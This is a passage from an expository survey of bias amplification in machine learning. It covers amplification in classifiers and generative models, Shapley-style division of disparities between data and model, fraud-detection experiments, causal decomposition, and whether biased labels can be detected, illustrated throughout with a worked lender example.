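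Amplification also varied unevenly with the size of the training set. It was lower for very small and very large sets than for those in between, whereas accuracy rose steadily with size. A network with very few examples may fail to learn the link, while one with many can learn to recognize the objects themselves.

Amplification was greatest early in training, when the networks were already accurate on pictures that followed the link but wrong about most of the others. To check the explanation, Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the network predicted inversion and the object defined the group. Early in training, the predictions then weakened the link. In another test, they blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group, and amplification became positive only once the group's picture was more visible than the class's.

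This pattern suggests that models may add disparity when they classify photographs of people, because gender may be easier to see than the attribute they are meant to predict. However, the experiments used artificial groups and only two classes. To check, a developer would also have to train a model to recognize the group, which may be undesirable in itself.

### Parameters, regularization and group size

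*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) derives formulas for Bell and Sagun's comparison in a simpler setting. The model is ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights. A random transformation of the features lets the number of parameters vary, which roughly imitates changing the size of a neural network. Amplification means that the ratio of the joint model's gap in squared error to the gap between separate models is above 1.

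The ratio depends on the number of parameters relative to the number of examples. When the two are about equal, a model has barely enough capacity to fit every example, including the noise, and its error on new data can rise sharply. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, half from each group, and more features than examples. The separate models are trained on 5,000 examples each, so their gap peaks at about 5,000 parameters, where the ratio falls below 1. The joint model's gap peaks at about 10,000 parameters, where amplification is greatest. Beyond that size, the ratio levels off but remains above 1. So even when the groups are balanced, the ratio partly reflects how many examples each model is trained on.

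Regularization, here a penalty on large weights, changes this. In the researchers' experiments, a strong penalty kept the ratio close to 1. As they weakened it, models with more parameters than examples amplified the gap and smaller models reduced it. When the number of parameters was close to the number of examples, the gap first shrank and then grew, so an intermediate penalty may be best.

The theory also covers a minority whose data vary in features that are constant for the majority. The joint model's error on this minority peaks at a model size that depends on the number of features per example and the share of features common to both groups. When the groups share few features, the minority's error can remain higher however large the model becomes. Adding parameters therefore does not always close a gap that comes from group imbalance.

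Joint training can also reduce disparity. Subramonian and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and gave false labels to 5% of the red training digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates, but a single network trained on both had similar rates for the two colours. A digit's shape relates to its correct label in the same way in either colour, so the more accurate labels on red digits also helped the network classify green ones.

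The theory is less reliable about training time. It treats longer training as a weaker penalty, so it predicts that amplification in large models grows during training. But in experiments by Bell and Sagun and by Hall and colleagues, amplification was strongest early in training. The formulas also assume that the data are roughly normally distributed, and Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify disparities by other mechanisms.

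### When removing amplification is free

In the borrower example, removing amplification lowers accuracy. The lender could reduce the approval gap from 0.60 to the 0.33 in the records by approving 45% of irregular earners at random, but accuracy would fall from 0.775 to 0.73. No other model would avoid this loss without a more informative feature.

Leino and colleagues proved a similar result for a classifier's tendency to over-predict the more common class. Suppose that three quarters of cases are positive, and that the features of the two classes follow bell curves whose centres are only half a standard deviation apart. The features then separate the classes so poorly that the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "positive" about 99% of the time, and any correction of this over-prediction makes it less accurate. If both classes are equally common, the optimal classifier in this model does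 not over-predict either one. Any over-prediction by a trained classifier must then come from learning, and can in principle be removed without losing accuracy.

To remove it, Leino and colleagues kept only the features with the strongest influence in each direction. They chose how many to keep to minimize over-prediction without reducing accuracy on the training data. The table shows the results, in percentages, for eight of their ten data sets. The method changed almost nothing on the other two.

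| Data set | Over-prediction, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA ("attractive" faces) | 7.7 → 0.2 | 79.6 → 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (birds and frogs) | 1.8 → 0.4 | 93.0 → 94.0 |
| Arcene | 2.7 → 1.2 | 68.9 → 74.2 |
| Glioma | 17.4 → 12.2 | 76.3 → 76.7 |
| Prostate | 47.3 → 10.0 | 52.7 → 90.2 |
| Smokers | 47.4 → 8.0 | 50.0 → 59.0 |
| Colon | 23.1 → 22.6 | 58.5 → 58.7 |
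| PC/Mac | 1.6 → 1.4 | 89.0 → 88.0 |

The prostate and smokers classifiers had been barely better than guessing, so their large gains come from repairing models that had learned very little. The CelebA result is stronger evidence, because an ordinary working network lost nearly all its over-prediction and no accuracy. Only the PC/Mac classifier became noticeably less accurate. These figures show that one source of amplification can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but they don't measure gaps between demographic groups, so they don't show that every resulting group disparity can be removed as easily.

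Tuning a model can involve a choice between minimizing amplification and maximizing accuracy. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, the regularization strength that minimized amplification was almost three times the one that maximized accuracy. Bell and Sagun instead changed the data to suit the model. Adding about 60% more faces annotated as Black narrowed that group's accuracy gap with every other group, even though the data were balanced before the addition. Sampling that group's existing faces twice as often also helped, but less.

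### Language and image generators

With generative models, the hard part is choosing what to compare the output with. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in missing pronouns. The same output scored +0.137 compared with equal shares of "he" and "she", +0.037 compared with Wikipedia, and −0.125 compared with US employment figures. Only the Wikipedia comparison comes close to measuring what the model added to its data, because Wikipedia was part of the training data.

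Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, made a much larger comparison possible by labelling the perceived gender of people in a web collection of some 400 million captioned images. For each of more than 2,000 words such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching images with the word's gender association in CLIP, which matches images to text, and in the image generator Stable Diffusion, both trained on this or similar data. A linear fit on the share of women accounted for 60–70% of the variation in the models' bias.

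The 60–70% figure measures how well a straight line relates the gaps in the data to the gaps in the model, so it is not the share of the disparity that comes from the data. A model that doubled every gap in its data would fit the line exactly and score 100%, even though it had amplified them all. The remainder is not all amplification either. Girrbach and colleagues note that it may include indirect effects of the data, for instance when a word often appears alongside another that is strongly linked to one gender.

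Open language models allow a similar check because their developers publish the training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined 220 occupations in the training data of OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Only 28 appeared more often with female words than with male ones. The base model's output under-represented women slightly more than the data did, and later training on instructions reduced the imbalance.

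Its successor, OLMo 3, shifts in favour of women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had the 7B version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state gender. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferences, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. An odds ratio of 3.14 would raise a 50% chance to 76%. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women, so the shift raised the overall share of female characters without removing the stereotypes.

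The fine-tuning data do not obviously explain this. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and mentions of the chosen occupations were mostly male. But the analysis did not cover the data for the two later stages, and the base model received a differently worded prompt. Either the later data or the prompt wording may account for some of the apparent amplification.

The type of request also matters. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared language models with surveys of people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. The models broadly matched the survey answers when asked directly about 22 roles, but over-represented men when generating media, approaching the 75% male share that researchers have found in film and television. The models may therefore be reproducing the fiction in their training data, and comparing them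 with a survey of the public cannot rule this out. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of image generators, avoids the problem of choosing a baseline for Stable Diffusion by examining only how gender bias changes with the image-generation settings.

Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compares a real-world gap between groups with a model's version of it and breaks the difference into steps. An ordinary classifier replaces only the last link in a causal chain, from people's characteristics to the outcome. A language model may also misrepresent how those characteristics differ between groups. Plečko's method substitutes the model's version of each link for the real one in turn and records how the gap changes. The baseline is the real world, so the change at each step can include errors the model learned from its training data.

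## Dividing responsibility when data and model interact

Plečko's method replaces one link of a causal chain at a time, much as Kleinberg and colleagues' telescoping identity changes a scoring rule one step at a time. The steps always add up to the whole difference, but the size of each can depend on which came before it, so it is hard to divide a disparity between data and model.

### Four gaps and two orders of repair

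Suppose a lender trained a weak model on records with biased labels, and its true positive rates for two groups differ by 20 percentage points. An auditor obtains corrected records and a stronger model, trains both models on both sets of records, and measures each gap on the same correctly labelled test data.

| Gap in true positive rates | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data | 20 | 10 |
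| Corrected data | 12 | 8 |

If the lender corrects the data first, the gap falls by 8 points, and switching to the stronger model then removes another 4. If it switches models first, the gap falls by 10 points, and correcting the data removes only 2 more. Either order removes 12 points and leaves a gap of 8, but correcting the data accounts for two thirds of the reduction in the first case and one sixth in the second.

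Alone, the two repairs remove 8 and 10 points, a total of 18, which is 6 more than they remove together. These 6 points exist only while the data are biased and the model is weak, so either repair removes them. For instance, the wrong labels might mislead the weak model more than the stronger one. If the repairs did not overlap, the gap after both would be 2 points, and their order would not matter. The overlap can also be negative. A newly collected feature may do little until the model is flexible enough to use it, so each repair looks less useful alone than in combination.

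Averaging the two orders gives the data 5 points and the model 7, which splits the overlap equally. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use it to explain differences between two populations, because attribution by a single order is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) makes the same argument for explaining why two forecast runs differ.

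Filling in the table for a real lender requires corrected data, which are often unavailable. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) instead has users add a known bias to a data set, apply a remedy, and compare the resulting predictions with the labels from before the bias was added. This fills in every cell, but only for the bias the users chose to add.

### A share for the algorithm and for every training example

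Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, extend the Shapley value to divide a model's performance between its learning algorithm and its training data. Each of the n training examples is a player, and so is the developer of the algorithm, A. The method, called Extended Shapley, also needs a baseline algorithm, B, such as a standard off-the-shelf method. Let v_A(S) be the performance of A after training on a subset S of the examples, and v_B(S) that of B. Yona and colleagues require the shares to satisfy five axioms:

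- An example that never affects either algorithm's performance gets nothing, and neither does a new algorithm that always performs exactly like the baseline.
- If the performance measure is the sum of two others, so are the shares.
- All the shares add up to the performance of A on the full training set.
- Two examples with the same effect on both algorithms get equal shares.
- If adding an example to the baseline's training set always has the same effect as switching to A, the example and A get equal shares.

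Only one rule satisfies all five. It gives the algorithm

φ_A = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S|)! / (n + 1)! ] · [ v_A(S) − v_B(S) ], summed over all subsets S

Each subset's weight is the probability of drawing it by first choosing a size between 0 and n, with every size equally likely, and then choosing a random subset of that size. The algorithm's share is the average difference in performance between the two algorithms when both are trained on the same subset, taken over many such draws.

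Most of these subsets are smaller than the training set the developer used, which can affect the result. In one test on health records, Yona and colleagues compared a random forest with a logistic regression baseline for predicting ovarian cancer. With all 1,000 training examples, the random forest was less accurate than the baseline (69.0% against 71.9%). Its share was still positive because it did better on smaller samples.

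A set of 1,000 examples has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so nobody can compute the formula exactly. The approximation shuffles the examples, adds them one at a time, and retrains both algorithms after each addition. Once an algorithm's performance is close to its level on the full set, the procedure stops retraining it and treats further changes in its performance as zero. Averaging over many shuffles gives an estimate of every share. Yona and colleagues used this method to compare five algorithms on 45,000 training examples from the Adult dataset.

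### A face test with a perfectly fair baseline

Yona and colleagues also applied the method to a model that classifies faces as male or female. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% showed Black people. They tested it on 800 photographs from a collection designed to balance sex and skin colour. The model was 94% accurate overall, but its accuracy was 22.9 percentage points higher for white men than for Black women.

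To divide this gap, Yona and colleagues defined performance as one minus the largest accuracy gap between any two of four groups (white men, white women, Black men and Black women). Their baseline was a hypothetical algorithm with no gap. Using Extended Shapley, they attributed 22.1 of the 22.9 points to the algorithm and the remaining 0.8 to the data. They concluded that the algorithm's design was responsible for most of the inequity.

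The choice of baseline largely determines this result. If B never has a gap, v_A(S) − v_B(S) is A's gap with a minus sign. The algorithm's share is therefore its average gap over random subsets of the photographs, and the data's share of 0.8 points is how much the gap on the full set exceeds that average. But a random subset contains, on average, the same 21% women and 5% Black people as the full set, so the calculation never compares these photographs with a balanced collection. Even if balanced photographs had reduced the gap to 5 points, the algorithm's share would still have been 22.1.

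A different baseline would give a very different answer. A would be responsible for 2.1 points if it were compared with an algorithm whose own gap averaged 20 points, and for none if it were compared with an identical algorithm.

A classifier that always gives the same answer, which Yona and colleagues suggest could be the fair baseline, does not work here. One that always answers "male" is right about every man and wrong about every woman, an accuracy gap of 100 percentage points. Tossing a coin would give 50% accuracy in all four groups. Yona and colleagues accept a baseline with low accuracy because they treat equity as desirable in itself. If reducing the gap always lowers accuracy, they expect the algorithm's share to be smaller under a measure that also rewards accuracy.

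The boundary between algorithm and data is also unclear. Before training, a neural network that had learned from more than 200,000 celebrity photographs converted each photograph into 128 numbers. Any skew in the celebrity photographs counts towards the algorithm's share. The shares of individual training photographs are more useful than the total because they suggest which photographs to collect. Photographs of Black women did most to improve equity, while photographs of men tended to reduce it.

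### How many players the data are

In another of Yona and colleagues' examples, a fifth of the population has the wrong labels in the training data. The baseline can draw only one straight boundary, so it cannot fit the wrong labels and classifies everyone in the test correctly. The more flexible algorithm A fits them and is right only 80% of the time. One could blame either the algorithm or the labels for the 20-point shortfall, since it required both. Extended Shapley assigns the algorithm only part of the blame.

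The algorithm's share of responsibility depends on how finely we divide the data. In the paper's simplified version, the population has three subpopulations, and A does worse than the baseline only if all three appear in the training subset. If each subpopulation counts as one player, the formula assigns the algorithm 5 of the 20 points. If the training set instead consists of 100 separate examples in the same proportions, nearly every subset of moderate size includes all three subpopulations, and the algorithm's share rises to 18.8 points, even though the labels and algorithms are the same. The lender's table counted the data as a single player, so its 5–7 split is not directly comparable with an Extended Shapley result.

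### Bank-account fraud

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, argue that unfairness comes from combinations of data and model, not from each separately. The researchers, mostly at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, used more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained models on the first six months of applications and tested them on the next two.

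They assigned each applicant to an invented group, A or B, and controlled how the group related to fraud. For each setting, they generated ten versions of the data and tried six learning algorithms with 50 configurations each. Each model could wrongly reject at most 5% of honest applicants overall. They then selected the models that caught the most fraud and compared the groups' error rates.

| Setting | What the researchers changed | Main result |
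|---|---|---|
| Group size | Group A made up 50, 90 or 99% of applicants | Fair on average, but erratic when one group was small |
| Fraud rate | Group A committed fraud two or four times as often | More honest applicants rejected in A, but less fraud missed |
| Ease of detection | Fraud rates were equal, but two new features revealed fraud better in B | More honest applicants rejected and more fraud missed in A |
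| False fraud labels | Some honest applicants in A had fraud labels in training, doubling A's apparent fraud rate | More honest applicants rejected in A |
| Missing fraud labels | A had twice the fraud, but relabelling some of it as honest in training hid the difference | Error rates roughly balanced |

Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. In any group with fraud rate p,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] · [(1 − precision) / precision] · true positive rate

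where precision is the share of rejected applicants who really are fraudulent. Suppose that the fraud rate is 2% in group A and 1% in group B, and that the model has the same precision and true positive rate in both. Its false positive rate must then be about twice as high in A, whichever algorithm produced it.

The same choice of model had different effects on different data, which is evidence that data and model interact. Random forests were the fairest models when the group was linked directly to fraud, but were the least fair and most erratic when fraud was easier to detect in one group. Hiding the group from the model balanced error rates when only fraud rates differed, but widened the gap in false positive rates when detectability differed.

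This supports the claim that a model's effect depends on the data, but it does not rule out separate contributions from data and model. The repairs in the lender's table also interact, yet correcting the data reduces the gap whichever model the lender uses. Pombal and colleagues did not try to divide any gap into shares. One of their results is also less surprising because the groups were artificial. In the group-size setting, people were assigned to groups at random, so a model that was not given the group had to be fair on average.

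Individual models still varied a lot. If applications arrived evenly over the eight months, a group with 1% of applicants would have only about a dozen frauds in the test data, so missing two or three more would change its false negative rate considerably. An auditor who tested only one model on such a group could easily mistake chance for a fault in the data or the model.

### Replacing real-world mechanisms one at a time

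Plečko's comparison of real and generated gaps requires a causal diagram with four kinds of variables: the group, background characteristics such as age, intermediate characteristics such as education and income, and an outcome. The group can affect the outcome directly, or indirectly through the intermediate characteristics. It can also be associated with the outcome without causing it, for example because one group is younger on average. Plečko calls this kind of association spurious.

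Write Y for the outcome, z for the background characteristics and w for the intermediate ones. If the diagram is right, the average outcome is

Σ E[Y | a₁, z, w] · P(w | a₂, z) · P(z | a₃), summed over all z and w

Setting a₁, a₂ and a₃ all to the same group gives that group's average outcome. Changing them from majority to minority one at a time, starting with a₁, divides the gap between the majority and minority averages into a direct, an indirect and a spurious effect.

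Each of the three factors in the formula is a mechanism that can come from either the survey data or the language model. Plečko starts with all three from the survey and replaces them with the model's one at a time, first the outcome mechanism, then the one for intermediate characteristics, and finally the one for the group and background. This gives three changes for each of the three paths, and the nine changes add up to the difference between the real gap and the model's gap.

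To produce its version of the outcome, the model receives the group, age, sex, education and income of a real survey respondent and writes a short story that also mentions whether the person smokes marijuana every month. At the next stage, the prompt leaves out education and income, so the model has to supply them too. At the last stage, the model supplies everything. A second language model extracts the answers from the stories. It agreed with a human reader in 96.4% of the sampled cases where the story was clear.

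Plečko tested ten open-weight models against three US surveys from 2023, using 8,192 respondents from each. The surveys covered marijuana use and diabetes by race, and low income by sex. The table shows the marijuana result for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Positive numbers are the percentage points by which use is higher among Black and Hispanic people than among white people.

| Path | Real gap | Change from outcome | Change from education and income | Change from group, age and sex | Model's gap |
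|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3.8 | +2.0 | +6.1 | −5.3 | −1.0 |
| Indirect | +0.2 | −1.3 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| Spurious | +1.8 | +1.9 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +5.8 |

In the survey, minority respondents were less likely to use marijuana than white respondents with the same age, sex, education and income. After the first two replacements, the direct effect reversed to +4.3 points (margin of error 2.9), which Plečko interprets as a stereotype. Once the model also supplied the group, age and sex, the direct effect was −1.0 points (margin of error 8.3), so the experiment does not establish a stereotype in stories the model writes entirely on its own.

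In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B, the direct effect on diabetes changed from +5.7 points in the survey to −1.8 in the model. Most of that change came from the outcome mechanism, which barely linked diabetes to race. The indirect effect also reversed, from +2.7 to −6.3, but the largest part of that change came from the model's version of the group and background characteristics. Comparing only the real and generated effects would not show that the two reversals had different main sources.

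Across all stages and surveys, the models exaggerated 15 to 44% of the real effects and reversed 7 to 44%, depending on the model. Three of the nine real effects were too small to distinguish from zero, so reversed signs in those cases may be due to chance.

The results also depend on causal assumptions that the survey data cannot fully test. Analysts must decide which characteristics the group can affect, and assume that characteristics such as income and marijuana use have no unrecorded common cause. If neighbourhood influences both, the method can assign part of its influence to the wrong path. The order of replacement is also fixed, because putting the model's group, age and sex into the real-world mechanisms would require estimating those mechanisms from limited survey data, while the chosen order needs only prompts.

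### Whether there is a unique split

The lender's four gaps, the amount each repair removes alone and the 6-point overlap are all facts about two data sets and two models. Assigning the overlap requires a further decision. The Shapley value divides it equally because its axioms treat the players symmetrically, but someone who thinks the lender should never have used such records could reasonably assign all 6 points to the data. Extended Shapley is unique only after someone has chosen a baseline, a performance measure and a way of dividing the data into players.

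Causal order does not settle the question either. In *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution*, Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) describe an alternative to averaging that changes causes before their effects, whereas Plečko's order starts with the outcome. A fixed order takes much less computation, since three mechanisms require only four combinations instead of the eight needed for averaging. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues consider it adequate if the effect of changing one mechanism hardly depends on the others.

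Even studies that average over every order can reach different conclusions about similar questions. Quintas-Martinez and colleagues and Budhathoki and colleagues both examined pay differences between American men and women, using the same causal diagram of education, occupation and income. In census data from 1994, Budhathoki and colleagues attributed nearly all the difference to equally educated men and women having different occupations. In survey data from 2015, Quintas-Martinez and colleagues attributed most of a gap of $7.91 an hour to different wages for men and women with the same education and occupation. The years and the measures of income differ, so both findings may be right, but neither shows how the pay gap divides in general.

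A split that depends on such choices can still help people decide where to look first. Budhathoki and colleagues give the example of a supply chain where too many things change every week for anyone to investigate them all. Reporting the results for every order is safer than reporting only an average. In the lender's case, the data account for between 2 and 8 points and the model for between 4 and 10. Both repairs help in either order, but the ranges overlap, so we cannot tell which cause is larger.

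A share is a poor guide to what a repair will achieve. The average gives the data 5 points, but in the table correcting the data reduces the gap by 8 points if it is done first and by 2 if the model has already been replaced. A lender that can afford only one repair should compare the 8 points from correcting the data with the 10 from replacing the model, along with the costs. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between the fraction of a disease due to a risk factor and the effect of an intervention. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains that some of them use such fractions only to summarize what they know about causes, without proposing any intervention.

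Some repairs do not require dividing responsibility between data and model. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose which causal paths to remove from a model's output. An analyst who generates fictional job applicants might remove the direct effect of sex on salary but keep differences that arise through education. The method adjusts a statistical model of the population accordingly, draws the applicants' characteristics from it, and has the language model write the text around them. The analyst still needs a causal diagram and has to judge which paths are acceptable.

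## Whether observed data can reveal their own bias

The auditor who measured the lender's four gaps had corrected records, but most lenders have only their original ones. When labels are biased, no analysis of the original records alone can show in general which labels are wrong, because correct and incorrect labels can produce exactly the same data.

### One data set, two accounts

Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant has a steady job, and half of each group has one. According to the records, 90% of group A's applicants with steady jobs repaid, as did 10% of those without. In group B, the figures are 45% and 5%.

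At least two accounts of group B fit these records. In the first, someone wrongly recorded half of the group's good borrowers as defaulters, and the true shares are 90% and 10%, as in group A. In the second, every record is correct, and people in group B repay half as often as people in group A with the same job status.

| Group B | Half the positives mislabelled | Records correct |
|---|---|---|
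| Recorded share who repaid, steady job | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Recorded share who repaid, no steady job | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| True share, steady job | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| True share, no steady job | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy of rejecting everyone | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy of approving the steady workers | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Empirical risk minimization rejects everyone in group B because, even among its steady workers, fewer than half have a positive label. Approving the steady workers would raise accuracy by 40 points in the first account and lower it by 5 in the second. More data of the same kind would not help the lender choose, because both accounts imply the same frequency for every combination of group, job status and recorded label. Any statistical test therefore has the same chance of each result under both. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values imply the same distribution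 of data.

*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) concludes that when base rates differ, nobody can determine whether unfairness comes from biased data or from the base rates themselves. This is true when only the records are available, but outside information can sometimes reveal the source.

The two accounts are part of a continuous range. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give the relation between true and recorded shares for people with the same features and group:

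recorded share = (1 − ε₁ − ε₀) · true share + ε₀

Here ε₁ is the proportion of positives recorded as negative, and ε₀ is the proportion of negatives recorded as positive. If ε₀ is zero, group B's records are consistent with any ε₁ up to 0.55. A higher value would require more than 100% of the steady workers to repay.

Training a model on the records does not reliably reveal their bias either. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that image models' internal representations of two groups moved further apart as the researchers corrupted more of one group's labels. But the representations differed somewhat even before any corruption, perhaps because the groups really looked different. Someone with a single data set sees only one level of separation and cannot tell how much of it comes from wrong labels.

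### Label bias counted as noise

Chen and colleagues' decomposition treats recorded labels as true. By that standard, the lender's classifier has no statistical bias or variance when records are unlimited. Its measured error is 0.10 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the whole gap counts as noise. This is correct in the second account. In the first, however, group B's outcomes are as predictable as group A's, and the classifier's true error in group B is 0.50 because it wrongly rejects the steady workers.

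Adding a more informative feature, the usual remedy for noise, would then fail. Even a feature that identified every good borrower would leave group B's measured noise at 0.25, because half of the group's good borrowers would still have the wrong label. Only a feature that predicted which records were wrong could lower the measured noise, and a model with that feature would reproduce the errors more exactly.

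Wang and colleagues' limit has the same weakness. If the groups are equally large, the best accuracy on the recorded labels is 0.825 without a constraint and 0.80 under equal opportunity. The constraint therefore appears to lower accuracy by 2.5 points, which no better algorithm could recover. But in the first account, the true accuracy is 0.70 for the unconstrained classifier and 0.90 for the constrained one, so the limit comes from the faulty records rather than from the borrowers.

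Measuring fairness on recorded labels can make a fair rule look unfair or an unfair rule look fair. In the first account, approving the steady workers in both groups satisfies equalized odds on the true labels, with a false positive rate of 0.10 in each group. On the recorded labels, the rate is 0.10 in group A but 0.37 in group B, so the rule fails the test. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) warns of the opposite mistake, where a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels but violates it on the true ones.

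### Auditing a sample

The most direct way to choose between the two accounts is to get better labels for some of the people. The lender should start with the steady workers in group B who are recorded as defaulters. In the first account, 45 of every 55 of them actually repaid, and in the second none did, so checking ten case files would almost certainly be enough to tell the accounts apart.

A smaller error rate is harder to detect but can still matter. Approving the steady workers becomes the better policy if more than one in eleven of those recorded as defaulters actually repaid. The lender would need to check hundreds of files to tell whether the true rate is slightly above or below that level.

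An audit also requires a better source of labels than the original. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, further ratings from the same managers would repeat their errors. If a bank refused someone a loan, there is no repayment record to check.

The bank could find out by approving some of the people it would normally reject. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, examine policies that grant more loans where predictions are uncertain. In their simulations, such policies could improve fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. But they warn that random approvals treat people with the same features differently, which may breach European non-discrimination law, and that experimenting may be unjustifiable or illegal in criminal justice and employment. Experimenting can also be slow. In one earlier experiment they cite, randomized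 policies took until the fiftieth round to overtake the fixed policy.

### Knowing how the labels arose

Sometimes the lender or hospital knows enough about its own procedures to undo the errors. Suppose a hospital counts every patient it hasn't tested for a disease as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) shows that if the choice of whom to test depends only on recorded features, the share of positives among tested patients with given features equals the true share. A recorded share of 0.45, the same as for group B's steady workers, would then mean a true share of 0.90 if the hospital had tested half of the patients with those features, and 0.45 if it had tested them all.

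This takes little work if the hospital kept a list of its tests. The weak point is the assumption about how doctors choose patients. A doctor who tests people because they look ill uses information that the records lack, so the tested patients are sicker than the untested ones. The records cannot show whether this happened.

*Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) aims to use biased decisions, such as a loan officer's approvals, to recover the decisions people deserved. It assumes that bias runs in one direction, so officers never wrongly favour the disadvantaged group or wrongly refuse the advantaged one. It also needs an auxiliary variable that affects what people deserve but does not directly affect the officer's decisions.

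Suppose job status is such a variable, and the recorded shares are now approval rates. Let p and q be the shares of deserving applicants with and without a steady job, a the share of deserving people refused in group B, and b the share of undeserving people approved in group A. Then

(1 − a)p = 0.45 and (1 − a)q = 0.05
p + b(1 − p) = 0.90 and q + b(1 − q) = 0.10

The only solution is p = 0.9, q = 0.1, a = 0.5 and b = 0, which is the first account. But the equations use the same p and q for both groups, following the paper's assumption that group has no direct effect on what people deserve. That assumption rules out the second account regardless of the data.

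### Bounds over a range of error rates

A lender that cannot determine the error rate can still work out how its conclusion depends on it. In the example, with errors only in group B's positive labels, the calculation gives:

| Share of group B's positives mislabelled | True share who repay, steady job | Accuracy, rejecting everyone | Accuracy, approving steady workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
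| 10% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 55% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.94 |

The lender now has to judge only whether the error rate is above or below 10%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell applied this kind of sensitivity analysis to criminal justice, where arrests stand in for offences. For COMPAS, they assumed that everyone recorded as reoffending really had, so the only errors in the records were undetected reoffenders. They then calculated which error rates COMPAS could have for each number of undetected reoffenders.

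*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automated such calculations and extended them to other defects, including people missing from the data. It reproduced the COMPAS bounds and then tested classifiers on 14 standard data sets. Small defects were often enough to make a fairness measurement uninformative. On Adult, with up to 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, the worst-case violation of equalized odds reached the maximum possible value. If a small group's positives make up only 3% of the data, a 5% error rate means that every one of them could be wrong. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as expected, because it does not use labels.

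Bounds require no new labels, but they may be too wide to support any conclusion. Adding assumptions narrows them, sometimes misleadingly. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed that label errors on COMPAS did not depend on a defendant's features, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. They warn that unrealistic assumptions create a false sense of security, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

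Sometimes even wide bounds are enough to show that a rule can be improved. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study data in which outcomes are missing for people whom earlier decision-makers rejected. They test an existing rule by filling in every missing outcome with the value that would make the rule right. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups and no less fair, that holds whatever the missing outcomes are.

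For example, suppose the existing rule rejects a type of applicant equally common in both groups. In each group, past loan officers approved 80 of every 100 such people, and 60 repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, approving all 100 would be the right decision for 60 of them, and rejecting them all would be right for only 40. If the officers had approved 60 people and 40 had repaid, the true share who would repay could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, and the test would not favour either policy. The method assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct and that the records contain both repayments and defaults for every type of applicant.

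### Assuming that the groups are alike

Many fairness methods avoid the problem by assuming that the groups do not really differ. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) calls this assumption "we're all equal" and contrasts it with "what you see is what you get", the view that the records are accurate. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) argues that an analyst usually has to assume a worldview of this kind, because the quantity that matters is rarely measurable.

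Equality rules out the second account but does not establish the first. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) also assumes that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. If the two groups are equally large, its formula for demographic parity gives true shares of about 0.77 and 0.04 in group A, and 0.69 and 0.12 in group B. In this third account, the records also make group A look better than it is. Approving group B's steady workers is still the better policy, but it adds about 19 points of accuracy instead of 40.

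"The groups are alike" can be an empirical claim or a moral one. Friedler and colleagues note that some people accept that groups differ today but think decisions should ignore differences caused by circumstances outside anyone's control. They cover both readings with a single axiom because the mathematics is the same. The distinction matters to the lender because the empirical claim implies that the records are wrong, while the moral claim can be right even if every record is correct. If the records are correct, approving group B's steady workers still lowers accuracy from 0.75 to 0.70, and the moral claim is a reason to accept that loss.

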